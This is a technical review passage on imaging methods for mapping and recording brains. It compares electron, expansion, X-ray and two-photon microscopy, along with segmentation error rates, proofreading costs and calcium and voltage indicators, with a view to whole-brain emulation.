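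There is much less evidence for whole human brains. Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that Nectome, a company McIntyre co-founded, had begun preserving an elderly woman's brain about two and a half hours after her death. Even that delay had damaged the brain. Fixing the brain at the moment of death would require planning the death around the procedure, which raises legal and ethical problems that better chemistry won't solve.

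### Types of electron microscope

In a transmission electron microscope, an electron beam passes through a thin slice and a camera records the whole field of view at once. A scanning electron microscope moves a focused beam over a surface point by point and measures the electrons that bounce back. Both can resolve details of a few nanometres in the plane of the image. Their depth resolution differs more, and it usually equals the thickness of the slice.

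The thicknesses below and the multi-beam speeds come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The pixel widths are typical of wiring maps, not the smallest the instruments can achieve.

| Method | How it gets through the tissue | Slice or layer | Pixel width | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-section transmission | A knife cuts the slices first; a grid or tape holds them | 30–100 nm | about 4 nm | about 100 million pixels a second per microscope while running |
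| Serial block-face scanning | A knife inside the microscope shaves the block after each image | 25–100 nm | 10 nm or more | one beam, but faster than ion-beam over wide areas |
| Ion-beam scanning | A beam of ions strips off a layer after each image | 5–20 nm | 4–8 nm | one beam; the slowest |
| Multi-beam scanning | A knife cuts the slices first; 61 or 91 beams scan each one | 30–50 nm | about 4 nm | 100–200 million voxels a second over real working time |

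Block-face imaging makes alignment easier because the block stays in place. Denk and Horstmann introduced the method in *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure* (2004). Their successive images typically shifted by less than 10 nm, and they could trace even the thinnest axons through slices 50 to 70 nm thick. But the knife destroys each slice, so a bad image can't be retaken.

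Slices that are cut off and collected can be imaged more than once. Horstmann, Körber and colleagues (2012), in *Serial Section Scanning Electron Microscopy (S3EM) on Silicon Wafers*, collected ribbons of hundreds of slices, each 35 nm thick, and imaged them with 3.7 nm pixels. These voxels are nearly ten times as deep as they are wide. An axon that runs parallel to the cut may appear in only one or two slices, where software most easily loses track of it. Ion-beam scanning produces voxels that are about equally fine in all directions, which makes tracing easier, but the milled surface becomes uneven after a few hundred micrometres. Technicians therefore cut large samples into slabs with a heated knife first.

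The two fastest methods image slices already cut from the tissue. *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits* describes six transmission microscopes that loaded slices automatically, ran continuously and together recorded 600 million pixels a second. In less than six months they imaged over 1 mm³ of mouse cortex, now known as the MICrONS volume. The largest previous mammalian dataset was about 0.07 mm³.

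Multi-beam microscopes are nominally faster. With 91 beams, each reading about 40 million voxels a second, they reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that sample changes and other downtime reduce the average to 100 to 200 million, or 3 to 6% of the burst speed. At 200 million voxels a second, one machine would image a cubic millimetre with 10 nm voxels in about 58 days and a human brain in about 190,000 years. Reducing downtime would increase the average speed more than adding beams would.

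### Faster scanning in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods record only some points at full quality. One of them, SmartEM, is about seven times faster than ordinary scanning (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The microscope first scans a slice quickly, a neural network identifies where the noisy image would probably cause tracing errors, and the microscope then slowly rescans only those places.

*ZoomSEM* (2026) uses a neural network to fill in detail that the microscope never recorded. Making pixels 16 times as wide in both directions cuts scan time about 256-fold, excluding overhead, which takes up most of a multi-beam microscope's time. The sharpened images closely matched real high-resolution ones, even for vesicles, and segmentation software performed almost as well on them. Any mistakes would matter most in the thinnest axons. If the full-quality pixels are 4 nm wide, the coarse ones are 64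 nm wide, which is wider than those axons, so the network has to infer their course from the surroundings.

Wildenberg, Boergens and colleagues (2025), in *Photoemission electron microscopy for connectomics*, used a laser instead of a scanning beam. The laser makes the slice emit electrons, which lenses form into an image of the whole field at once. *A new window into the brain* presents this as a way to make wiring maps cheaper and available to more laboratories.

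A method from Harvard Medical School and the University of California, San Diego, requires less cutting. Akhbarona's *مجهر يكشف وصلات دقيقة كانت تغيب عن خرائط الدماغ* (2026), a Moroccan news report from November, describes slices about 20 times thicker than usual and a three-dimensional resolution of about 15 nm or better. The description fits the technique that Kuan, Phan and colleagues demonstrated on slices more than 500 nm thick in *Scalable electron tomography for connectomics*. In a single image of such a thick slice, structures at different depths would overlap. Tomography tilts the slice to image it from several angles, then computes its three-dimensional structure from those images, much as a hospital CT scanner does. Kuan and colleagues limited the range of tilts to save time.

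Cutting tissue into 500 nm slices takes 2,000 cuts per millimetre, compared with about 33,000 for 30 nm slices, so there are far fewer chances to lose a slice. The method also leaves the slices intact. According to Akhbarona, it took about one-fiftieth as many images as conventional electron tomography. The serial-section methods behind today's connectomes photograph each slice from only one angle, so the method isn't 50 times faster than they are. The team has tested it on tissue samples and expects that imaging a whole mammalian brain will require machines that prepare and handle the slices automatically.

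### Split and merge errors

Segmentation software makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the synapses on a detached piece aren't assigned to any known cell. A merge error joins two neurons and creates false connections. Developers usually prefer settings that produce more splits and fewer merges, because a proofreader can reattach a detached piece more easily than separate several fused cells.

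Even rare errors add up over a long axon. If the software goes wrong with probability p at each slice, the chance of following an axon correctly through n slices is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon 1 mm long crosses 50,000 slices at a spacing of 20 nm. If tracing software averages one error per 50,000 slices, it will trace only 37% of such axons correctly. To trace 90% correctly, it could make only one error in about 475,000 slices. The same accuracy for axons 10 cm long would allow only one error in 47 million slices.

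People have to correct the errors that automated segmentation leaves behind. Proofreading the map of the female fly brain took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. At the same rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take around 17,000 person-years, and probably longer because mouse neurons are much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that manual proofreading would make up more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome.

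PATHFINDER (Januszewski et al., *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, 2025) automates much of the work of reconstructing neurons. It predicts likely ways to join fragments of neurons, then judges whether each resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. Human proofreaders make similar judgments. For instance, they know that a shape with two cell bodies must include parts of different neurons joined by mistake. In a sample spanning all the layers of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the best earlier method. The paper estimates that this could let proofreaders work up to 84 times faster.

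If the full 84-fold gain held for a whole mouse brain, 17,000 person-years of work would shrink to about 200. The sample gives limited support for that, because it contained no axons that cross the brain, which are the hardest to trace correctly. But a second system, RoboEM, also suggests that large savings are possible. It follows axons by steering along them through the images, and its developers estimate that it costs about 1/400 as much as manual correction for cortical tissue. Protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own molecular label, could also make tracing errors less damaging.

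### The main scans

| Specimen | Volume | Neurons and synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | 302 neurons; about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions | Traced entirely by hand |
| Female fly brain (2024) | about 0.04 mm³ | 139,255 neurons; about 50 million synapses | Whole brain |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | about 0.04 mm³ for the brain, plus the cord | 166,691 neurons; many millions of synapses | Whole nervous system |
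| Human cortex (2024) | about 1 mm³ | about 16,000 neurons among 57,000 cells; about 150 million synapses | 104 cells at the data's first release in 2021 |

The worm map combined images from several animals, which worked because worms of the same sex have nearly identical neurons. Each fly map comes from one individual. Dorkenwald and colleagues' *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) maps the female brain from serial-section transmission images. The male map used ion-beam scanning, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as fully proofread. It also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so an emulation based on it could include circuits for moving the legs and wings, which a model of the brain alone would lack. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the male map's publication in September 2026, calls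 it the largest brain map to date.

The zebrafish larva may be the next animal to have its connectome completed. The Harvard Gazette already lists it as complete, but in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described several imaged brains for which proofreading was still under way.

The human sample came from a 45-year-old woman. Surgeons removed it to reach the source of her epilepsy and preserved it quickly, avoiding the delay usual with tissue taken after death. According to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*, the team cut it into 5,019 slices, each 30 nm thick, and spent a year imaging them. PetaPixel's *Groundbreaking Images Reveal the Human Brain at Nanoscale Resolution* (2024) gives the thickness as 34 nm. At those thicknesses, the slices add up to a wide slab only 0.15 to 0.17 mm deep.

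*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample in which a few axons made up to 50 synapses on a single neuron, while most connections were weak. The sample has about 25 times the volume of a fly's brain, but less than a millionth of the volume of a human one. Its circuit is less complete than the fly's because many axons in human cortex run for centimetres. Most of those in a slab this thin enter at one face and leave at another, so nobody can tell which neurons they came from.

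### What the images leave out

Heavy metals stain membranes and dense clusters of protein without distinguishing one protein from another. An electron micrograph therefore shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but not its receptors or the neuron's ion channels, even though most of these molecules are still in the tissue.

Most large scans cannot resolve gap junctions, the electrical connections between neurons, because the two membranes lie only about 2 nm apart, which is less than the width of a pixel. The fly maps therefore leave them out. According to a grant proposal for the Harvard work, also titled *Scalable electron tomography for connectomics*, connectomics has almost entirely ignored them. The new tomography did reveal gap junctions in mouse cerebellum.

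Some transmitters can be inferred from electron microscopy images. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to distinguish six transmitters, using synapses from fly neurons whose transmitter was already known. People can't reliably see the differences between these synapses. The network identified the correct transmitter for 87% of individual synapses, and for 94% of neurons when its predictions for all of a neuron's synapses were combined.

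At that rate, about 8,000 neurons in the female fly brain would be labelled with the wrong transmitter. Even a correct label doesn't always show what effect a connection has. Glutamate usually excites neurons in mammals but often inhibits them in flies, because the receptors differ. The network also can't identify a transmitter or peptide unless it has been trained on labelled examples of it. In mammals, the shape of a synapse usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits, but is little help in identifying neuromodulators.

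Another approach is to label the molecules before staining the tissue. Ordinary antibodies are too large to get deep into fixed tissue unless a detergent first opens the membranes, which ruins them for electron microscopy. Xiaomeng Han and colleagues used small antibody fragments that need no detergent (Harvard MCB, *Lichtman Lab Pairs Immunolabeling with Connectomic Data*). They photographed the fluorescent labels with a light microscope, then stained the same tissue and imaged it with an electron microscope. This shows where particular proteins are on the wiring map. A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, but the method can map only a handful at a time because a light microscope can separate only a limited number of colours.

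## Confocal, expansion and X-ray microscopy of fixed tissue

A light microscope could in principle show proteins and wiring in the same images, but for a long time its images were too blurry to trace dense wiring. Researchers have now overcome this by swelling the tissue, and have used light microscopes to trace small blocks of mouse brain at synaptic resolution. X-ray microscopy is less developed, but it works on much thicker samples, so it could avoid most of the slicing.

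### The confocal microscope

An ordinary fluorescence microscope lights up the full thickness of a sample, so light from above and below the focal plane blurs the image. A confocal microscope focuses a laser to a point in the sample, and its lenses focus the returning light onto a pinhole in front of the detector. Light from that point passes through the pinhole, but light from other depths is spread out when it reaches the pinhole, because it focuses in front of or behind it, and the surrounding plate blocks most of it. The microscope scans the point across one plane and then moves to the next depth. Spinning-disc models can scan hundreds of points at once through a rotating disc of pinholes.

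A confocal microscope's pinhole removes out-of-focus haze but does little to reduce the blur from diffraction. With green light and a good water-immersion lens, this blur is about 280 nm wide and 730 nm deep, so one spot can cover a thin axon and parts of its neighbours. When only a few neurons are labelled, dark tissue separates them, so the blur does little harm, and anatomists have long traced neurons this way. But mapping a connectome requires every neuron to be visible, and neighbouring axons then merge in the image.

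### Swelling the tissue

Edward Boyden's laboratory introduced expansion microscopy in 2015. Ten years later, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, described a version called LICONN, which makes mouse brain tissue about 16 times longer in every direction. It has five main steps:

1. The technician perfuses the brain with a fixative that contains acrylamide, an ingredient of the gel, and cuts it into slices 50 micrometres (µm) thick. Further chemicals attach to the proteins and give them anchors that can bond to a gel.
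2. Each slice soaks in acrylamide and sodium acrylate. These link into a mesh of long chains that runs through the whole tissue and holds the proteins by their anchors.
3. Detergent at 95 °C unfolds the proteins and breaks the bonds between them. This takes 100 minutes. Without it, the tissue would resist the swelling and tear.
4. In pure water, the charged groups on the chains repel one another, and the gel draws in water until it is about four times as long in every direction.
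5. A second gel, which doesn't swell, holds the first one open while the technician adds a third gel that does. More water then brings the total expansion to about 16-fold.

A dye that binds to nearly all proteins makes the tissue visible. Cells appear bright, with dim gaps between them.

The microscope is no sharper than before, but the objects are now further apart. The effective resolution, measured in the original tissue, is

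effective resolution = optical resolution / expansion factor

LICONN's measured expansion factor averaged 15.4, so its blur of 280 by 730 nm corresponds to 18 nm laterally and 47 nm in depth in the original tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues round these figures to 20 and 50 nm. Expansion also reduces the displacement caused by labels. An antibody is about 10 nm long, enough to shift a fluorescent signal noticeably at this scale, but in expanded tissue that length corresponds to less than 1 nm of the original.

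Swelling also makes the tissue almost transparent. The gel is mostly water, so it bends light by nearly the same amount everywhere and scatters little of it. The lens then limits how deep the microscope can image. LICONN's lens could focus 0.6 mm into the gel, which corresponds to about 39 µm of tissue before expansion.

### How accurately LICONN traces neurons

The largest LICONN block came from mouse cortex and measured 396 × 109 × 22 µm before expansion, just under a million cubic micrometres. A spinning-disc confocal microscope imaged it in 6.5 hours, at an average of 17 million voxels a second.

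Tavakoli and colleagues tested whether people could follow axons in such images, using mice in which a few neurons made a green fluorescent protein. Two tracers saw only the general protein image, without the green signal, and followed 37 stretches of axon totalling 0.88 mm. They took one wrong path, a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre, though one error is too few to give a reliable rate. In a similar test on dendrites, the tracers found 259 of 289 spines, the small knobs on thin necks where most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit.

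The team then trained a flood-filling network, a kind of segmentation software already common in electron microscopy, on a block of hippocampus. They measured its edge accuracy, the share of a hand-traced path that it reconstructs correctly.

| Stage | Edge accuracy | Split errors |
|---|---|---|
| First segmentation | 80.1% | 413 |
| After software joined the fragments | 92.8% | 31 |
| After people proofread the block | 95.6% | 14, all at spines |

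Tavakoli and colleagues describe the automated accuracy as comparable to the best results from electron microscopy, but they compare it with published figures from other tissue. Mapping neighbouring slices of the same brain with both methods would be a stricter test. The 69 axons in the test set were also short, averaging 26 µm. The results are good evidence that LICONN can show the local wiring of a small block, but they don't show how often it would lose track of an axon that runs for centimetres.

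### What molecular labels add

LICONN can also label chosen proteins in other colours in the same images. Several of these proteins are directly relevant to the unknowns in a model neuron.

| Labelled protein | What it marks | What it tells a modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Bassoon | The site on an axon that releases transmitter | Where the synapse is |
| SHANK2 | The receiving side of an excitatory synapse | That the connection excites |
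| Gephyrin | The receiving side of an inhibitory synapse | That the connection inhibits |
| GluN1 | Part of a receptor for glutamate | Which receptor responds |
| Ca_V2.1 | A calcium channel on the axon side | Something about how the synapse releases transmitter |
| K_V3.1b | A potassium channel found in some inhibitory neurons | The cell's type, and something about its excitability |

On 11 dendrites in mouse cortex, 90% of the synapses were excitatory and 10% inhibitory. Almost all the spine heads had only an excitatory synapse, while 93.5% of the synapses on dendrite shafts were inhibitory. These results support the common practice in electron microscopy of inferring an axon's effect from whether it contacts spines or shafts.

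Each label needs its own colour, and a microscope can separate only a few colours. One solution is to predict some labels from the protein image. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network on about 14,000 antibody-labelled excitatory synapses. The network then located synapses in unlabelled images with a score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed synapses and no false detections. Another is to wash the antibodies out and apply new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report imaging more than 20 proteins in one mouse brain specimen this way, using a method called multiExR.

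Labels could also show the gap junctions that most electron microscopy maps leave out. The LICONN team labelled connexin-43, a protein that forms gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and mapped these junctions alongside excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Most gap junctions between neurons contain connexin-36 instead, so a map for an emulation would need an antibody that recognises connexin-36 after the heat and detergent. Some proteins lose the site that their antibody binds to, and the team had to search for antibodies that still worked.

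A successful label shows that a receptor is present, but estimating a synapse's strength from the label's brightness would require calibration against recordings from living neurons.

### Protein barcodes

Most tracing errors happen because grey axons look so similar. The PRISM method gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which software can treat as colours. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) injected mice with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Each infected neuron received a random selection of these genes, and the resulting tags filled it out to its fine branches. At least three weeks later, the team removed the brains, expanded slices fivefold and stained a few tags at a time, washing out the antibodies between rounds. Twelve rounds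 of imaging covered all 18 tags and five synaptic proteins in 10 million cubic micrometres of hippocampus.

Eighteen tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, combinations. Software can use them to separate touching axons that have different tags and to rejoin pieces of a broken axon that have matching tags. Doing both let the software trace axons about eight times as far, on average, before making an error as it could with a single colour. In simulations, it could also use the tags to reconnect axons across gaps much wider than a lost slice, which makes missing tissue less damaging.

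The eightfold gain is over single-colour light microscopy, not electron microscopy, and it applies only to labelled neurons. Just 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the block had any tags. With voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nm, the images were too coarse for a dense reconstruction of the wiring. Park and colleagues propose combining barcodes with higher expansion and a stain for the whole tissue, which would make PRISM similar to LICONN with added barcodes.

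They also suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. There would be about a billion combinations for 70 million neurons, but that assumes the tags are well spread. If each neuron has a chance p of carrying any given tag, and the tags are independent, the probability that two neurons match on all n tags is

(p² + (1 − p)²)ⁿ

In the experiment, p was about 0.22 among the labelled cells. With 30 tags at that rate, a typical neuron would share its barcode with about 230 others in the brain. If p were 0.5, most neurons would have a unique barcode. The viruses would therefore have to infect more cells and deliver more tags to each. Shared barcodes are a limited problem, though, because software mostly has to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours, and two neurons with the same barcode will usually be far apart.

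A more basic limit on barcoding for human emulation is that neurons have to make the tags while they are alive, so the method can't be used on a brain donated after death.

### Distortion, uneven labelling and scale

Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, list several weaknesses of expansion microscopy. The gel can distort over long distances, handling can damage it, and stains can mark cell boundaries inconsistently.

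Smooth distortion affects measurements of size more than it affects a wiring map, because it moves an axon and its neighbours together and leaves their connections unchanged. LICONN's expansion factor varied by about 11% between samples. Volume depends on the cube of length, so an 11% error in the factor becomes an error of about 36% in the volume of a spine. Modellers might want to estimate the strength of a spine's synapse from that volume. Measuring the expansion of each sample separately would reduce this error. Tears are worse than smooth distortion because they can cut axons.

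On uneven labelling, Collins and colleagues reply that newer stains for proteins and membranes have made boundaries much clearer. The LICONN team checked for untraceable spots by examining 38 small cubes at random places in the cortex block. An expert could trace 285 of the 306 spine heads in these cubes (93%) to a dendrite. That rules out large untraceable regions in this block, but it would still leave some synapses that can't be assigned to a neuron. Consistency between laboratories is also a practical problem. Both the LICONN and PRISM teams found that sodium acrylate varied in quality from batch to batch, and the PRISM team had chemists make it for them.

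Scale is the most serious objection. At the speed of the 6.5-hour scan, one microscope would take about 285 days to image a cubic millimetre and 350 years to image a mouse brain. Tavakoli and colleagues note that they had not optimised for speed, and that many microscopes could work on separate slices of gel. They also expanded slices 300 µm thick, using stronger anchoring chemicals and longer softening, and the images looked as good as those from thin slices. To image deeper than the lens could focus, they imaged the top layer of a gel, cut most of it off and imaged the next layer, repeating this for 12 rounds. Each cut fell inside a layer they had already imaged, so no tissue was lost between layers. The final volume was 205 µm deep.

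Other microscopes are much faster. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM illuminates expanded tissue from the side with a thin sheet of light, so a camera can record a whole plane at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it records 946 million voxels a second and has imaged entire mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. But even with fourfold expansion, its effective resolution is 250 nm sideways and 750 nm in depth, about the same as a confocal microscope's in unexpanded tissue. Its images are sharp enough to follow sparsely labelled axons across the whole brain, but not to trace dense wiring. A new lens and expansion of up to 12-fold should bring the sideways resolution to between 50 and 150 nm, which is still too coarse for dense tracing.

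A microscope that matched ExA-SPIM's speed with voxels as small as LICONN's would image a mouse brain in about six years, so a few such machines would be enough. No one has yet combined that speed with that detail. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no high-throughput pipeline for expansion connectomics, though they thought one likely in the relatively near future. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), E11 Bio, the non-profit behind PRISM, aimed to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year and predicted a mouse connectome within five years. Five tenfold increases from PRISM's 0.01 mm³ block would cover a mouse brain of about 450 mm³, but each would also require the chemistry and tracing to work in larger pieces of tissue.

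Some protocols expand tissue to 24 times its original length, which would make a human brain more than 3.5 metres long. Technicians would have to cut the brain up before or after expanding it and keep track of every piece.

### X-ray tomography

X-rays pass through millimetres or even centimetres of tissue, so X-ray tomography can image a solid block instead of a thin slice. The strongest sources are synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators in which fast electrons give off X-rays.

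Soft tissue barely affects X-rays, so sharp images require heavy-metal stains and a great deal of radiation. The required dose rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so five times finer detail takes 625 times the dose. At high doses, the resin around the tissue softens and eventually falls apart. Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, addressed this by embedding the samples in a tough resin from the nuclear and aerospace industries, cooling them to below −178 °C, and writing software to correct for the remaining movement. The tissue survived more than 10 billion grays, whereas a few grays over the whole body can kill a person.

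X-ray ptychography moves a narrow beam across the sample in overlapping steps and records how the X-rays scatter at each one. Software then calculates an image with detail much finer than the beam's width. The study's best resolution was 38 nm in all directions, in a piece of mouse brain measuring 10 × 10 × 5 µm. Electron microscopy afterwards showed that the samples' membranes were still intact.

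Bosch and colleagues also used the electron images to check how well people could identify synapses in the X-ray images. In a larger sample, scanned at a lower dose and a resolution of about 50 nm, people judged whether random one-micrometre cubes contained a synapse. They recognised 65% of the cubes that did, and 80% of their positive judgements were correct. Results tended to be better in the 38 nm sample, but they came from only 29 cubes. Automatic segmentation still made split and merge errors in the thinner branches. X-ray images can therefore show many synapses, but not yet reliably enough for a connectome.

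The 38 nm sample was also only about a billionth of the volume of a mouse brain. An earlier method, X-ray holographic nanotomography, covered 300 × 200 × 1,000 µm at a resolution just under 100 nm, which is too coarse for the thinnest axons. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* found that a form of ptychography matched the holographic method closely in contrast and resolution on the same piece of brain, so the choice between them may depend mainly on speed. Bosch and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to larger samples. They suggest cutting tissue into slabs 10 to 50 µm thick and scanning them at a tilt, and they expect newer synchrotrons to provide brighter beams. Slabs that thick would need about a thousandth as many cuts as 30 nm slices.

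### X-ray maps of whole human brains

X-rays can already image a whole human brain at lower resolution. *Fly through a human brain at cellular resolution, free, in your browser*, a March 2026 news release, describes the Human Organ Atlas, which shows intact human organs at scales from the whole organ down to single cells.

SYNAPSE, an alliance of Asia-Pacific synchrotrons that began in 2020, plans to map an entire human brain at 0.3 µm. Stampfl, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *SYNAPSE* that several facilities would share the work. *Synchrotron for Neuroscience* (2022), a conference abstract, gives a speed of 1 mm³ a minute. At that speed, one instrument would need a little over two years of continuous scanning. The map could show cell bodies and thicker branches, but a 0.3 µm voxel is six times as wide as the thinnest axons and more than ten times as wide as the gap at a synapse. That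 is far too coarse for a connectome, although the abstract says that the map would reveal the brain's connections.

Expanding the tissue before X-ray imaging might provide finer resolution. A 0.3 µm voxel would correspond to 30 nm of the original brain with tenfold expansion, and to 15 nm with 20-fold expansion. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (Collins, 2026) reports the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. A company expanded mouse cortex 18-fold and stained it with gold, but the gel then shrank to about eight times the original size. The scan showed cell bodies but no axons or dendrites, probably because the gold had settled in the wrong places. The gold had also soaked only a few hundred micrometres into the gel.

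The experiment used a laboratory X-ray machine, which is much weaker than a synchrotron. A synchrotron beam would destroy the watery gel, so Collins proposes freezing it and adding chemicals that protect against radiation. No one has shown that either method works for this purpose. Gold could worsen the damage by absorbing X-rays and heating the sample.

Even if these problems are solved, the extra volume from expansion would offset much of the gain in speed. Collins puts the fastest current synchrotron systems at about 0.5 mm³ a minute. After tenfold expansion, one such system would need about 1.7 years to image a mouse brain and about 4,600 years to image a human brain. Twentyfold expansion, which would bring the effective voxel size within the usual range for synaptic resolution, would take eight times as long.

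## Two-photon and related recordings in living animals

The firing rates and spike timing that a model has to match must come from living animals. In small animals, light microscopes can record far more neurons at once than electrodes can. But the neurons first need a gene for a fluorescent sensor protein, and most animals also need a window in the skull.

### Exciting molecules only at the focus

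A fluorescent molecule absorbs a photon and, a few nanoseconds later, emits another of slightly longer wavelength. A filter can separate this emitted light from the laser light. In an ordinary microscope, one photon of visible light carries enough energy to make a molecule glow, so molecules glow all along the beam. In a two-photon microscope, which Winfried Denk and colleagues demonstrated in 1990, the laser is infrared and each photon carries only about half the energy needed. A molecule glows only if two photons reach it within about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds of each other.

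The chance of such a coincidence is proportional to the square of the light's intensity. Suppose a beam of power P crosses a plane of tissue, and its cross-section there has area A. The intensity is P/A, and the total glow from that plane is proportional to

one photon: A × (P/A) = P,  two photons: A × (P/A)² = P²/A

The total one-photon fluorescence is therefore the same in every plane the beam crosses, apart from losses in the tissue. Two-photon fluorescence is strongest at the focus, where the beam is narrowest, and falls to a hundredth of that strength in a plane where the beam is ten times as wide.

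The square also makes the signal fade quickly with depth. Scattering and absorption weaken the light exponentially on its way to the focus, so at a depth d the signal is proportional to

P₀² e^(−2d/ℓ)

where P₀ is the power entering the brain and ℓ is the attenuation length. Brooks and colleagues put ℓ at 112 to 155 µm in brain tissue for light of 920 nm, which means that the signal falls tenfold for every 130 to 180 µm of depth. At 500 µm it is between 1/630 and 1/7,500 of its value at the surface. Restoring it would take 25 to 87 times as much laser power.

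Eventually, more power stops helping, because the light near the surface becomes so intense that even two-photon excitation makes molecules glow there, and this background hides the signal from the focus. Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Three photon microscopy of mouse brain structure and function*, put the depth limit at 0.6 to 0.9 mm, depending on how many cells carry the fluorescent label.

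Three-photon microscopes use even longer wavelengths, which scatter less. Their signal depends on the cube of the light intensity, which further suppresses the background. *Superficial Bound of the Depth Limit of Two-Photon Imaging in Mouse Brain* reports that, in mice with many labelled neurons, two-photon images lost contrast within a few hundred micrometres of the surface, while three-photon images kept it. The usual depths below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

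| Method | Wavelength | Glow is proportional to | Usual depth in mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-photon | Visible light | Intensity | 0.2–0.3 mm |
| Two-photon | 700–1,040 nm | Intensity squared | 0.6–0.8 mm |
| Three-photon | About 1,300 nm or more | Intensity cubed | 1–1.3 mm |

In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported recording activity 2 mm deep in mice, well beyond the last figure, and imaging blood vessels at 2.5 mm. Their laser fired 100,000 pulses a second instead of a million pulses a tenth as strong. This kept the average power, and so the heating, the same but raised the three-photon signal 100-fold. A lens with a wider view also collected over ten times as much of the scattered glow.

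But using fewer pulses slows the imaging. Taking a 120 × 120 pixel image 6.18 times a second requires about 89,000 pulses a second even at one pulse per pixel, which is nearly all the laser supplied. The team recorded at most 44 neurons at once at these depths, in lightly anaesthetised mice.

### Calcium indicators and missed spikes

The most common calcium indicators are a family of proteins called GCaMP, which change shape and brighten when they bind the calcium that enters a firing neuron. One version, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its full brightness and about 150 to dim by half. A newer one, jGCaMP8f, brightens in 2 to 7 milliseconds and dims by half in about 40.

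If a neuron fires two spikes 10 milliseconds apart, the indicator GCaMP7f is still brightening from the first when the second arrives, and the recording shows one larger rise. This makes it difficult to count and time spikes that occur in quick succession. Isolated spikes are easier to detect. Rahman and colleagues report that a single spike typically brightens another indicator, jGCaMP8s, by about 70%, and calculate that about 300 photons per neuron per second would be enough to detect the spike with 99% confidence.

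The microscope's speed often limits time resolution more than the indicator does. A typical two-photon microscope images a single plane 30 times a second, but a volume of several planes only 1 to 5 times. At 2.2 measurements a second, a neuron that averages 4 spikes a second fires about twice between measurements. A faster indicator would make those spikes harder to detect, because jGCaMP8f would lose nearly all its glow before the next measurement, while the slower GCaMP6s would keep roughly half.

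Calcium recordings can show which neurons respond to a stimulus and roughly how strongly. They are much less useful for fitting a model's spike timing, and they barely register the small voltage changes that make a neuron more or less likely to fire.

### Voltage indicators

Voltage indicators sit in the cell's membrane and can show both spikes and smaller voltage changes. But their signals are weak and brief. A spike usually changes the brightness by 10 to 30% for 0.3 to 2 milliseconds, and the membrane can hold much less fluorescent material than the inside of the cell. Brooks and colleagues drew boxes around the cell bodies of cortical neurons and found that membrane filled only about 18% of each box, so a beam that scans the whole box spends most of its time on places with no indicator.

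Near the surface, ordinary one-photon excitation works better. For all but one of the indicators Brooks and colleagues tested, two-photon excitation needed at least 10,000 times as much power per cell to produce the same brightness. But below about 200 µm, they could no longer distinguish cells from the background with one-photon light.

Their limit of about 12 neurons at depths beyond 300 µm assumes a common type of laser that fires 80 million pulses a second. Fewer, stronger pulses make neurons glow more for the same heating. In an experiment they cite, 125 milliwatts (mW) was enough to record 17 neurons instead of 1 when the rate was reduced to 250,000 pulses a second.

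Newer microscopes take advantage of this. Zhong, Natan and colleagues (2025), in *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo*, used a laser with a million pulses a second. Two nearly parallel mirrors split each pulse into 100, which land side by side a nanosecond apart and so scan a line without moving parts. The team recorded 182 neurons in mouse visual cortex 800 times a second, and 225 neurons about 385 times a second. Both sets of neurons were only about 0.13 to 0.14 mm deep, so these results don't contradict the limit of 12.

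When Zhong and colleagues discarded every other frame of the faster recording, most of their measurements hardly changed. Only capturing rapid bursts of firing required the full 800 frames a second. An emulation project might therefore manage with fewer than the 1,000 measurements a second that Marblestone and colleagues called for in 2013, at least for this type of neuron and indicator.

The recordings also supplied a quantity that a wiring map lacks, which is how strongly each neuron fires at a given voltage. For every neuron, the team fitted

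firing rate = A × (voltage signal)^p

The exponent p ranged from 0.6 to 4.9 across the 182 neurons, with a median of 2.17. A model that gave every neuron the same exponent would be inaccurate for many of them.

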